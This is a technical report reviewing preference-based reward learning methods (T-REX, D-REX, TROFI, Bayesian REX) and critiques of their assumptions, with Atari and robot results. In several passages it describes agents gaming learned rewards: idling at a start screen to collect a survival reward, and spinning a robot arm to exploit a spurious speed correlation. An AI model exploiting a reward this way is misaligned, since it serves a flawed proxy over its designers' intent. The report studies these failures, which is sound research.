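The rankings so far came from true scores, which a real user would not have. To measure the effect of ranking mistakes, Brown and colleagues used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling. They took a correct ranking of nine poor demonstrations and repeatedly swapped adjacent ones. T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the 36 pairs, or about five pairs. But these swaps mostly produce mild errors, between demonstrations of similar quality, whereas a person who misunderstands the task could rank the worst demonstration near the top.

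Brown and colleagues then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare the Atari demonstrations. The workers had a short description of the game and chose the better demonstration in each pair they watched. Each pair received six votes, and the most common answer became the label. Brown and colleagues dropped ties and pairs where the most common answer was "Not Sure". They describe the labels as 63% to 88% accurate, although their detailed results give 58.6% for Enduro.

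T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders, more than 80% of the labels were correct, and the scores were close to those from the true ranking. In Beam Rider, only 63% of the labels were correct, but the score rose slightly to 3,457. In Q\*bert, the score doubled to 66,082. These last two successes are weaker evidence of robustness, because rewarding survival alone works well in both games, so an agent may not need an accurate ranking to score highly. The score fell from 587 to almost zero in Enduro and from −2 to −13 in Pong.

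T-REX also needs relatively few human judgements. Ranking 12 demonstrations takes at most 66 pairwise comparisons, all made before the agent starts training. A 2018 method by Ibarz and colleagues, which combined demonstrations with preferences, used 3,400 comparisons collected while the agent was learning. T-REX scored higher than that method in Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest and lower in Beam Rider, Enduro, Hero and Pong, though T-REX learned from much worse demonstrations.

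### Rankings without a human ranker

If the demonstrator is still learning, later attempts are usually better than earlier ones, so demonstrations can be ranked by recording date without anyone having to judge them. Brown and colleagues tried this with three simulated robots. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the best demonstration in the worst set reached a distance of 12.5. T-REX reached 46.9 with the true ranking and 51.4 with the order of training. For Hopper, the corresponding figures were 3.7, 15.1 and 10.7. Neither ranking worked for Ant, a four-legged robot, with the better of its two sets of demonstrations. The best demonstration in that set travelled 54.6, while T-REX travelled 7.3 with the true ranking and 1.3 with the order of training.

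Most collections of demonstrations do not show anyone learning. Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), the method in the follow-up paper, creates its own worse examples. It clones the demonstrator's behaviour, then runs the clone at different noise levels, replacing each chosen action with a random one with probability ε. For Atari, Brown and colleagues used ε = 0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and recorded 20 episodes at each level. D-REX labels an episode with less noise as better than one with more, then trains a reward on these labels as T-REX does.

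D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, including Beam Rider, where it scored 7,220 against the demonstration's 2,216. The exception was Pong, where D-REX lost by an average of 9.5 points, while the best demonstration won by 14. Pong was also the only Atari game in which D-REX did not do better than the survival reward.

With the automatic ranking alone, the learned reward function often gave a small reward for staying alive, and some agents sat at the start screen collecting it instead of playing. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them last. They acknowledge that this builds in some knowledge of the task, and that doing nothing may be the right choice in very dangerous situations. The fix also works only for failures the designer has anticipated.

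*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that performance may not fall steadily with added noise in more complex tasks. Brown and colleagues found a nearly steady decline in their nine tasks, and they proved a version of this result under simplifying assumptions, such as a clone that is equally likely to be right in every state. But in their Breakout experiments, a little noise helps, because a clone with no noise may never launch a new ball after losing one. This is why their Atari noise levels start at 0.02 instead of zero.

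*Imitating the Imperfect* also points out that both T-REX and D-REX train an agent on a fixed reward, and that the agent can reach states that appear in none of the demonstrations. The network extrapolates the reward in those states, so its output may be wrong. The method's main advantage is that the agent can outperform its demonstrators, but an agent that does so will almost inevitably reach such states. The network may also have learned to reward a feature that was only correlated with good play in the demonstrations.

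### Ranked demonstrations in offline learning

One way to limit the risk is to keep the agent close to the recorded data. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *TROFI*, use T-REX for offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings without letting it act in the environment. They were motivated by video game development, where a studio may have large amounts of player data but no reward function. Trajectory-Ranked Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning (TROFI) learns a reward from a ranked subset of the recordings and uses it to label every step in the full set. It then trains a policy to maximise the learned reward, with a penalty for actions that differ from the recorded ones.

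The main test used 12 datasets from three simulated robots, scored on a scale where 100 is about expert level. TROFI averaged 84.8, compared with 82.7 for the same algorithm with the true reward, 48.6 for behavioural cloning and 36.3 for a constant reward. TROFI scored far higher than the constant reward, which shows that the ranking contributed useful information.

The apparent advantage over the true reward is less certain, because Sestini and colleagues chose the best fraction of trajectories to rank for each dataset separately. With one fraction for all 12 datasets, TROFI's average is between 80.0 and 82.3, slightly below the true reward's. The researchers plausibly suggest that a learned reward might sometimes do better because it can make long-term returns easier for the algorithm to estimate. In one dataset, rescaling the true reward to resemble the learned one improved the policy.

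TROFI needs few ranked trajectories. With only 5% of the trajectories ranked, which means ten for one Hopper dataset, its average score was still 80.3. When Sestini and colleagues moved 20% of the trajectories to random positions in the ranking, the score on one HalfCheetah dataset fell only from 92.5 to 90.0. In the same test in a 3D game, the score fell from 34.5 to 33.8, but a constant reward scores 33.1 there, so that result shows little about how well TROFI tolerates ranking errors. All the rankings came from true returns, and Sestini and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

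On 12 further datasets from a simulated robotic hand, TROFI averaged 10.7 and behavioural cloning 58.9. Training on the true reward did no better, averaging 10.3, so TROFI's low score there is probably due to the offline learning algorithm rather than the learned reward.

### Preferences over decisions

T-REX, D-REX and TROFI all assume that people prefer the recording with the higher sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people often judge the quality of the decisions instead. They compare two short clips of a fast car. In the first, the car is heading straight for a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the second, the car scrapes the wall but narrowly escapes a crash. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because it ends before the crash, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

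Knox and colleagues propose a model based on regret, which measures how far a clip departs from the best decisions:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)],

where V*(s) is the expected return from state s with optimal play, which equals the Q* of the best action there. Their model has the same form as Bradley-Terry, but with the negative of the regret in place of the sum of rewards. They collected judgements from people on Mechanical Turk about clips from a grid world in which an agent makes deliveries. The regret model predicted these judgements better and led to policies that matched people's interests better. That is direct evidence against the summed-reward model, though it comes from one simple environment.

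They also prove that even unlimited comparisons of summed rewards can leave the right policy undetermined. One of their examples is a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who compares outcomes without error ranks winning first, playing safe second and losing last in both cases. If people make mistakes in the way Bradley-Terry assumes, the frequency of those mistakes reveals how large the differences in reward are. T-REX cannot use this information because it reduces the votes on each pair to a single label.

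They also prove a result about the constant that cancels when T-REX compares snippets of equal length. In a task where the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, changing the −1 to +1 leaves all of these comparisons the same but makes it optimal to avoid the goal forever. In their grid worlds, learning from summed rewards failed badly unless they added a workaround for this problem.

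The objection is weaker for judgements about whole episodes. Knox and colleagues show that the two models agree when both recordings start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events. The workers who judged the Atari demonstrations compared full episodes, which come close to these conditions. But T-REX applies each judgement to snippets that nobody compared, and a snippet from the better episode may have lower reward or higher regret than one from the worse episode.

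Many of the same researchers partly defend the usual method in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023). If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed rewards, the algorithm learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for the others. Used as a reward, the exact advantage has the same optimal policies as the true reward. Without discounting, its expected sum over an episode equals the policy's return minus the best possible return, so it would also rank policies correctly.

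Errors in the approximation can still make the learned values around a loop of states add up to slightly more than zero, in which case the agent gains by going round the loop forever. The defence also applies only loosely to T-REX, because an advantage depends on the action, while T-REX's reward depends only on what is on the screen.

Switching to the regret model and calculating regret exactly would again require solving the task for every candidate reward, because regret depends on Q* and V*. Knox and colleagues approximate regret in their experiments.

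## Sampling thousands of rewards from rankings: Bayesian REX

Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX) starts from the same ranked demonstrations as T-REX but produces thousands of reward functions instead of one. It keeps the assumption that people prefer the recording with the higher sum of rewards, so the objections to that assumption apply to it too. In return, each proposed reward is very cheap to check. Brown and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry formula as the likelihood,

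P(D | R) = Π exp(βR(B)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))),

with one factor for each pair in which someone preferred recording B to recording A. The parameter β expresses how reliable the preferences are. The preferences don't have to form a complete ranking, so a user can leave out pairs that are too hard to judge.

### Only the last layer is unknown

MCMC over every parameter of a deep network would still be slow, so Brown and colleagues sample only the weights of the last layer. They first train the whole network on the rankings and several prediction tasks, then freeze all the other layers. The frozen layers turn four consecutive game frames into 64 numbers, the features φ(s). The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so the reward has the linear form R(s) = w · φ(s), where w is the vector of weights.

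As with a policy's feature counts, the return of a recorded trajectory τ is w · Φ_τ, where Φ_τ is the sum of the features over all the states in the recording. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pass every state of every demonstration through the frozen network and store each demonstration's feature sum.
2. Start from a random weight vector w of length 1, and compute its likelihood times its prior probability.
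3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, then divide by the length of the result. This gives a new vector w′, also of length 1.
4. Divide the likelihood times the prior for w′ by the same quantity for w, and use this ratio to accept or reject w′ by the usual MCMC rule.
5. Repeat from step 3.

Dividing by the length stops the chain from drifting towards ever longer vectors. It would otherwise do so because doubling w doubles every difference in return, which makes the observed preferences more probable under any reward that agrees with them. The division also keeps the proposals symmetric, because the chance of proposing w′ from w depends only on the angle between them, so the ratio in step 4 needs no correction factor.

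The sampler compares full demonstrations instead of snippets, so each preference applies to the recordings that someone ranked. Pre-training still uses snippets for most games.

### A toy posterior

Consider an invented game with two features, enemies hit and minutes survived. Three demonstrations, ranked from worst to best, have feature sums of (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5). Suppose that β = 1 and that only four weight vectors are possible, all equally probable before anyone sees the ranking.

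Under w = (0.6, 0.8), the three returns are 2.2, 3.6 and 5.8. The middle demonstration beats the worst by 1.4, so that preference has probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.4)), or about 0.80. The other columns follow the same way. The likelihood is the product of the three probabilities, and dividing it by the sum of all four candidates' likelihoods gives the posterior.

| Weights (hits, survival) | Middle over worst | Best over worst | Best over middle | Likelihood | Posterior |
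|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.471 | 0.25 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.703 | 0.37 |
| (0, 1) | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.613 | 0.33 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.099 | 0.05 |

A reward for survival alone is more probable than a reward for hits alone, even though hits may be the true objective. The better players both hit more and lasted longer, so we cannot separate the two effects using the ranking. The fourth candidate, which penalises survival, gets two of the three comparisons wrong but still has a probability of 5%.

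We can add up the likelihoods directly when there are only four candidates, but with 64 continuous weights the sampler uses likelihood ratios instead. If it were at (0.6, 0.8) and the proposal were (0.8, −0.6), the ratio would be 0.099/0.703, so it would move with a probability of about 14%.

Raising β to 10 gives the first three candidates a posterior probability of 0.33 each and lowers the fourth's to 0.0006. At a high β, the likelihood nearly rules out rewards that contradict the ranking but hardly distinguishes between those that agree with it.

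The formula also multiplies the three comparisons as if they were independent evidence. That is right if a person judged each pair separately and could have made a different mistake each time. If the person ranked all three recordings at once, the comparison between best and worst follows from the other two. Leaving it out raises the fourth candidate's posterior from 0.05 to 0.10. Using every pair in a ranking can therefore make the posterior too narrow. In a ranking of 12 demonstrations, 55 of the 66 pairs follow from the other 11.

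### Why each proposal is cheap

Let m be the number of demonstrations, T the number of states in each, N the number of proposals, k the number of features, and |R| the number of calculations needed to pass one state through the whole network. If every parameter could change, each proposal would require a new pass for all mT states. The total cost would grow in proportion to

m × T × N × |R|, written O(mTN|R|).

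With the lower layers frozen, the program makes those mT passes only once, at a cost of mT|R|. Each proposal then needs m products of w with a stored feature sum, and each product takes k multiplications. The total is

O(mT|R| + mkN).

The large factor |R| no longer multiplies the number of proposals. From the layer sizes that Brown and colleagues give, one pass through their network takes roughly 5 million multiplications. Suppose there are 12 demonstrations of 2,000 states each and 200,000 proposals. Passing every state through the network for each proposal would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ multiplications. The frozen version takes about 1.2 × 10¹¹ to prepare the feature sums and another 1.5 × 10⁸ for all the proposals together, which is about as many as passing 30 states through the network.

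The formula leaves out the comparisons. After computing the 12 returns, the program still has to evaluate one Bradley-Terry factor for each of the 66 pairs. This takes little time with 12 demonstrations, but the number of pairs grows with the square of m, so with several hundred fully ranked demonstrations, evaluating the pairs would take longer than computing the returns.

Bayesian REX processed 100,000 proposals with 66 preferences in about 5 minutes on a laptop processor, or 3 milliseconds each. Each proposal requires only a few thousand operations, so most of the time probably went on software overhead. Standard Bayesian IRL takes more than 10 hours per sample, which is at least 12 million times as long.

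The 5 minutes don't include pre-training the network, which Brown and colleagues did on a graphics processor, or training an agent on the resulting reward. Training a new policy still takes 50 million frames of reinforcement learning, but only once per chosen reward rather than once per proposal.

### Settings for the Atari games

Brown and colleagues gave the sampler the same 12 demonstrations per game as T-REX, with all 66 preferences taken from the true scores. They set β = 1 and ran the chain for 200,000 steps. They discarded the first 5,000 steps as burn-in and kept every 20th sample after that, which left 9,750 reward functions per game. The noise had a standard deviation of σ = 0.005, except in Seaquest, where it was 0.05.

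The effect of setting β to 1 depends on the size of the returns. In Beam Rider, the average sampled reward gives a return of 17.1 to a partly trained agent with a true score of about 481, and 22.7 to another with a score of about 703. Under the model, that difference of 5.6 means a person would prefer the better agent 99.6% of the time. Only 63% of the Mechanical Turk workers' labels for this game were correct. With labels like those, the sampler could accommodate the mistakes only by favouring weight vectors that give the demonstrations similar returns. The labels in these experiments came from true scores, so they don't show how well β = 1 would work with human judgements.

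Because the noise level is small, the chain may also fail to cover enough of the posterior in 200,000 steps. Brown and colleagues list rapid mixing, meaning that the chain moves quickly through the posterior, among the assumptions behind their performance bounds. The available evidence comes from a workshop paper on an earlier version of the method, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, in which Brown and Niekum (2019) plotted three randomly chosen weights from a Breakout chain and judged that they appeared to mix rapidly.

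That chain also used σ = 0.005, but it required the absolute values of 65 weights to sum to 1, so the average weight was about 0.015 in size and the noise was a third of that. The later version requires the squares of 64 weights to sum to 1, so a typical weight is about 0.125 in size and the same noise is 4% of that. Each step is about eight times smaller relative to the weights, which makes the earlier plots weak evidence about the later chain.

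As a rough calculation, suppose that all weight vectors of length 1 were equally probable and the sampler accepted every move. With 64 weights and σ = 0.005, the correlation between the current vector and the starting vector would take about 1,270 steps to fall to 37%. The 9,750 samples would then estimate an average about as precisely as 77 independent samples, of which only about four would lie below the 5th percentile.

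The chain can cross the real posterior faster because it covers a smaller region, but the sampler also rejects some moves, which slows the chain down. The effective number of samples could therefore be higher or lower than 77. A user could check by running several chains from different starting points and comparing the results. Each chain takes about 10 minutes. The concern is much smaller for Seaquest, where the same calculation gives a correlation time of about 13 steps.

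### What 12 demonstrations cannot determine

The likelihood depends on w only through the differences in return between pairs of demonstrations, w · (Φ_B − Φ_A). With 12 demonstrations, at most 11 of these differences are independent, because the others can be found by adding or subtracting those. Since w has 64 dimensions, there are at least 53 independent directions in which changing w affects none of the differences, so the preferences carry no information about those directions.

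Suppose the toy game had a third feature for time spent in a bonus level, which none of the three players reached. Its sum would be zero in every demonstration, so no comparison would depend on its weight. A positive weight would remain as probable as a negative weight of the same size. The real features rarely measure a single thing like this, but the same holds for any combination of features whose total is the same in all 12 demonstrations, as long as the prior treats both signs alike.

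In such a direction, the positive and negative values cancel in the exact posterior average. An agent trained on the mean reward would then be indifferent to bonus levels, even though individual samples could assign them large positive or negative rewards. A policy that spent most of its time in bonus levels would get very different returns under different samples. This spread is useful because it identifies behaviour that the demonstrations give no information about, but its size comes from the prior and the fixed length of w, not the data.

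These undetermined directions do less harm the more the features reflect what matters in the game. If pre-training has encoded everything relevant to good play in a few combinations of features, 11 differences may be enough to weight them correctly.

### The prior on the worst demonstration

Brown and Niekum used a uniform prior in the workshop version. In the later version, Brown and colleagues also require that the return of the lowest-ranked demonstration not be negative. They say they added this restriction so that an agent could train well on the sampled rewards. They got better results without the sigmoid that T-REX uses, and without it the reward can be negative. If the reward is negative at most steps, an agent may do best by ending the game as soon as possible. The restriction makes such rewards less likely.

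The formula they print for this prior cannot be right. It allows a weight vector only if

exp(βw · Φ₁) < 0,

where Φ₁ is the feature sum of the worst demonstration. An exponential is always positive, so the formula would give every reward a probability of zero and leave nothing to sample. Brown (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, his doctoral dissertation, prints the same condition. The text beside it is clear in both places, and the prior it describes is

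log P(w) = 0 if w · Φ₁ ≥ 0, and −∞ otherwise.

In the toy game, the worst demonstration has returns of 1, 2.2, 2 and −0.4 under the four candidates. The prior therefore excludes the last one, (0.8, −0.6), and the posterior probabilities of the other three become 0.26, 0.39 and 0.34.

Both texts add that the prior is harmless. They argue that the likelihood does not change under affine transformations of the reward, so the prior only shifts the range of the returns. An affine transformation multiplies the reward by a constant a and adds another constant c at every step. For two recordings with T_A and T_B steps, it changes the difference in return from R(B) − R(A) to

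a(R(B) − R(A)) + c(T_B − T_A).

Multiplying the reward by a changes the likelihood because it has the same effect as changing β. Adding c changes the likelihood only if the two recordings differ in length. T-REX compares snippets of equal length, but the sampler compares whole demonstrations, which can differ greatly in length.

In the toy game, adding 0.2 per minute to the fourth candidate changes it from (0.8, −0.6) to (0.8, −0.4), which is just enough to raise the worst demonstration's return from −0.4 to 0. If the argument were correct, the likelihood would stay at 0.099, but it rises to 0.179 because the better demonstrations are also longer and gain more from the addition.

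The effect can be large over a full game. Two of the partly trained Beam Rider agents last about 1,370 and 2,970 steps on average. A bonus of 0.001 per step adds about 1.6 to the difference between their returns, which multiplies the modelled odds of preferring the longer game by about five. If the better demonstrations tend to be longer, as in the toy game, rewards with a survival bonus have a higher likelihood, whether or not survival is part of the task.

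The argument would hold for a constant added once to each demonstration's return, regardless of the demonstration's length, but the sampler has no such constant. When a proposed vector gives the worst demonstration a negative return, the sampler rejects it and keeps the current one. The prior therefore excludes some rewards, including the only candidate in the toy game that penalises survival. Such candidates matter for estimating how badly a policy might do, because they give a low return to a policy that survives without playing.

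The prior doesn't remove all of them. In Beam Rider, enough sampled rewards still gave the no-op policy a large negative return to expose it. It is hard to tell from the published results how much the restriction changes the bounds, because Brown and colleagues also changed the features and the normalisation of w. Rerunning the sampler with a uniform prior and the same features would answer the question.

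### Comparison with Bayesian IRL in small gridworlds

Brown and colleagues compared Bayesian REX with Bayesian IRL on 100 random gridworlds. Each had 36 squares, four binary features and random true reward weights. The agent could move in four directions, and moves were deterministic. Episodes never ended, and the discount factor γ was 0.9. Each demonstration lasted 20 steps. Both methods used β = 50 and received the correct features.

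For each method, the researchers computed the best policy for the mean reward and measured its policy loss under the true reward. The absolute values of the true weights summed to 1, so returns lay between −10 and 10, and the loss could not exceed 20. The poor demonstrations were random walks, ranked by their true returns.

| Method and data | 2 demos | 5 demos | 10 demos | 20 demos | 30 demos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
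| Bayesian IRL, optimal demonstrations | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian REX, ranked random walks | 1.779 | 0.421 | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Bayesian IRL, random walks | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.078 | 3.158 |
| Bayesian REX, optimal demonstrations preferred to random walks | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

With 10 or more demonstrations, Bayesian REX learned as much from ranked random walks as Bayesian IRL learned from the same number of optimal demonstrations. Random walks visit the four features in different proportions, so ranking the walks shows which proportions are better. With only two walks, Bayesian REX has a single comparison to learn from. Bayesian IRL does far better with two optimal demonstrations because every action in them rules out rewards under which another action would have been best.

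Bayesian IRL failed on the random walks, even when given more of them. With β = 50, the method assumes that the demonstrator almost never makes a clear mistake, so it favors rewards under which aimless steps make sense. A lower β would have weakened this effect but could not have produced a good reward, because a random walker's actions contain no information about the goal.

To give Bayesian IRL some of the ranking information, Brown and colleagues tried a 2018 variant by Cui and Niekum that learns from examples labelled good or bad. Of 20 ranked random walks, they labelled the top ones good and the bottom ones bad. The lowest policy loss, 0.843, came from labelling two of each, while Bayesian REX reached 0.006 with the same 20 walks. The variant had less information, because good and bad labels can't express a full ranking. The experiment is good evidence that rankings are valuable, but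 it doesn't show that Bayesian REX makes better use of the same data.

When both methods received only optimal demonstrations, their policy losses were close with two demonstrations, at 0.045 for Bayesian IRL in this run and 0.051 for Bayesian REX. With 30, the loss was 0.006 for Bayesian IRL and 0.034 for Bayesian REX. Bayesian REX stopped improving after 20 demonstrations, probably because further comparisons with random walks added little. The gap of 0.028 with 30 demonstrations is small compared with the maximum loss of 20, but these were easy tasks with four known features.

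The rankings were also better than a person could provide, because the simulator ordered the walks correctly even when their returns were almost equal. The test measures only the policy for the mean reward, so it doesn't show whether the spread of the sampled rewards is accurate. Gridworlds of this size would have allowed a check like the one for QVIRL, which counted how often the true reward fell inside a 90% interval.

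The gridworld results are hard to extend to Atari because the Atari network has many more features. Five demonstrations can provide four independent differences, enough to inform all four weights in a gridworld. The loss of Bayesian REX there fell from 1.779 with two demonstrations to 0.421 with five. The Atari network has 64 features, so informing all of its weights in the same way would take at least 65 demonstrations, and Brown and colleagues had 12.

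## The learned features and what they can miss

Every reward that Bayesian REX samples is a weighted sum of the same 64 features, so anything the features leave out has no effect on any sample. A network learns these features from the 12 demonstrations before sampling starts.

### Five training tasks

The network's input is four consecutive greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers in all. Four convolutional layers, which detect local visual patterns, and two fully connected layers reduce these to 64. Brown and colleagues train this encoding on five tasks at once, using a weighted sum of the losses. They set the weights by experiment.

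| Task | Input | Prediction | What the encoding should keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics | Encodings of two consecutive states | The action taken between them | The movement of the player's own ship or car |
| Forward dynamics | An encoding and an action | The next encoding | Short-term changes in the surroundings |
| Temporal distance | Encodings of two states from one demonstration | The number of steps between them | Long-term progress |
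| Variational autoencoder | One encoding | The original four frames | Everything visible on the screen |
| Ranking loss | Encodings from two ranked demonstrations | Which demonstration ranks higher | Whatever separates good play from bad |

The first four tasks are self-supervised, meaning the right answers come from the recordings themselves. Inverse and forward dynamics also require the demonstrator's actions, which T-REX does not use, so someone with only video of the game could not train on these two tasks.

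Brown and colleagues describe the target of forward dynamics as the next state in their summary, but as the next encoding, predicted five steps in a row, in their implementation details. A network trained only to predict the next encoding could do so perfectly by giving every state the same encoding, but the other tasks rule out that solution.

Every task except the autoencoder applies a single linear layer to the encoding. This encourages the network to store information in a form that a weighted sum can use, which matters because the reward is also a weighted sum of the features. In the temporal distance task, the linear layer can accurately predict the time between two states only if some weighted sum of the features rises steadily with time. A reward that puts weight on this sum is higher for later states, whether or not the agent has achieved anything. That is useful if progress takes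 time, but it also makes it easy to reward long games.

Videos of the encodings support some of these expectations. In Enduro, certain features rise when the agent passes a car and others fall when a car passes the agent, which matches how the game keeps score. In Breakout, breaking a brick often causes a small spike in the encoding, and many features drift with elapsed time. In Space Invaders, the autoencoder's reconstruction tracks the enemy ships but seems not to track the player's. Brown and colleagues think the encoding probably includes the player's position anyway, because inverse dynamics requires it. They could have tested this by training a small model to predict the ship's position from the 64 numbers.

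### Scores in five Atari games

Brown and colleagues tested the features and the sampled weights together by training agents on the mean reward and on the MAP (maximum a posteriori) reward, the single most probable sample. They averaged the scores over 30 episodes. GAIL cannot learn from rankings, so they gave it ten demonstrations about as good as the best one in the ranked set.

| Game | Best demonstration | Mean reward | MAP reward | T-REX | GAIL |
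|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 | 370 |

Two tables in the paper's appendix swap the mean and MAP scores given in the main text. This report follows the main text, and separate evaluations of the same agents support that order. In Enduro, for example, the agent trained on the mean reward scored 497 in a further set of episodes, and the MAP agent scored 134.

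Both agents beat the best demonstration in all five games, and the agent trained on the mean reward beat T-REX in three. The comparison with T-REX doesn't isolate the effect of Bayesian inference, because the two methods also differ in their features and in how they scale the reward. T-REX's scores come from the best of three training runs, while Brown and colleagues report no variation between runs for Bayesian REX. Beam Rider is again weak evidence, because rewarding survival alone works about as well as the learned rewards. The survival reward does much worse in Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest, so the learned rewards must contain information about those games beyond survival.

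The mean reward did much better than the MAP reward in Enduro and somewhat better in Seaquest and Space Invaders. A plausible reason is that a single sample has arbitrary weights in directions the demonstrations leave undetermined, and an agent may optimize for them. Averaging over samples largely cancels these weights.

### What each kind of training contributes

Brown and colleagues also trained the features on the ranking loss alone and on the four self-supervised tasks alone, then sampled weights and trained agents as before. These results come from one of the tables with reversed columns, so each entry below gives the scores for the two rewards without identifying which score belongs to which reward.

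| Game | Ranking loss only | Self-supervised tasks only | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 3,817 and 4,276 | 144 and 180 | 5,505 and 5,870 |
| Breakout | 390 and 410 | 360 and 367 | 391 and 393 |
| Enduro | 473 and 479 | 0 and 0 | 135 and 488 |
| Seaquest | 671 and 675 | 674 and 683 | 606 and 735 |
| Space Invaders | 1,396 and 1,482 | 391 and 396 | 961 and 1,119 |

Self-supervised features were enough for Breakout and Seaquest but failed completely in Enduro. In Beam Rider, they led to scores far below the demonstrations' average of 686. An encoding can therefore predict actions, time and pixels reasonably well but still lack the features a linear reward needs to distinguish good play from bad.

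The case for adding the self-supervised tasks to the ranking loss is weaker. Brown and colleagues say that the combination beats the ranking loss in three of the five games, which is true if one compares the better score of each pair. But in Enduro the better scores differ by only 9 points, and the one large gain is in Beam Rider, where a high score is weak evidence. The ranking loss alone does clearly better in Space Invaders. The researchers added the self-supervised tasks because they feared that features trained only on a few rankings would overfit, but these scores show little sign of overfitting.

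The ranking loss also trains the features on the same 66 preferences that later serve as evidence for the weights. Before sampling starts, pre-training has already tuned the features so that a weighted sum of them can reproduce the ranking. Bayes' rule assumes that the features were fixed without reference to that evidence, so using the preferences twice tends to make the posterior too confident.

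### Ensembles and dropout

Ensembles and dropout are two common ways to estimate uncertainty without MCMC. An ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting points, and their disagreement is treated as uncertainty. Dropout switches off a random part of a network, and repeating this gives a range of predictions. For their ensemble, Brown and colleagues trained five T-REX networks on different samples of snippets. For dropout, they trained one network on the rankings alone and used 50 random masks, each removing about half of the last layer's weights.

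The agent trained on the ensemble's reward scored 5,925 in Beam Rider and 1,165 in Space Invaders, slightly more than the agent trained on Bayesian REX's mean reward. It scored less than that agent in Breakout, with 254, and in Enduro, with 282. The dropout agent had the highest score of any method in Beam Rider, at 7,243, but scored only 53 in Breakout, 112 in Enduro and 388 in Space Invaders. The ensemble and dropout agents both scored zero in Seaquest.

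Bayesian REX was therefore the most consistent of the three at producing good policies, though a policy's score doesn't show whether the method's risk estimates are right. In principle, the ensemble has one advantage over Bayesian REX, which doesn't account for uncertainty about what the features should be. Each of the ensemble's networks learns its own features, so their disagreement includes some of this uncertainty, although five networks give only a rough estimate of it.

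### The uncertainty that sampling leaves out

The variance of a policy's return splits into two parts. If φ stands for the feature network, then

Var(return) = E[Var(return | φ)] + Var(E[return | φ]),

where the outer average and the outer variance run over all the feature networks that the data allow. The first term comes from uncertainty about the weights once the features are known, and the second from disagreement between feature networks. Bayesian REX computes Var(return | φ) for one network and treats the second term as zero.

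Suppose two feature networks explain the demonstrations equally well. A policy's return has a mean of 50 under the first and −50 under the second, with a standard deviation of 5 under each. Across both networks, the return has a standard deviation of about 50 and a 5th percentile of about −56. Someone who had frozen the first network would report a standard deviation of 5 and a 5th percentile of about 42.

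If a relevant feature is missing, the samples don't reveal that it is missing. Two states with the same encoding receive the same reward under every weight vector, and two policies with the same feature counts have the same return in every sample, even if one is far worse under the true reward. The samples therefore can't differ over a missing feature, whereas they could differ over the bonus level in the earlier toy game.

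The learned features are at particular risk of missing small objects. The autoencoder's loss covers the whole picture, and a ball of 2 by 2 pixels occupies about 0.06% of a frame, so leaving it out increases the loss very little. Training on the other tasks may still preserve the ball, but only if the ball is useful for those tasks.

A feature may also work on the demonstrations but fail elsewhere. The trained Breakout agents scored far more than any demonstration, so they spent much of their time on screens unlike any in the network's training data. If the network encodes such a screen badly, every sampled reward uses the same bad encoding. Brown and colleagues list good feature pre-training among the conditions for their safety bounds and leave detecting missing features to future work.

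### Accurate on preferences, wrong about the task

Daniel Brown and four colleagues later studied how badly a reward can fail when it predicts preferences well. Their paper, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), examines causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that is merely correlated with the true cause. They used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a person or scratches an itch on the person's arm.

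The researchers added random actions to an expert policy for each task, much as D-REX does with a cloned policy. This gave 324 trajectories of varying quality, and comparing every pair by true return gave 52,326 preferences. They trained a reward network on these preferences and tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. The network's input included everything the true reward depends on. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

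| Task | Accuracy on test preferences | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher return than the good one, so poor reinforcement learning doesn't explain these failures. In Reacher, for instance, a policy that folded the arm and spun it had a predicted return of 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward. The data contained a slight correlation between high speed and high reward, and the agent exploited it at speeds far beyond those in the data. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint angles and velocities greatly improved the result in Reacher.

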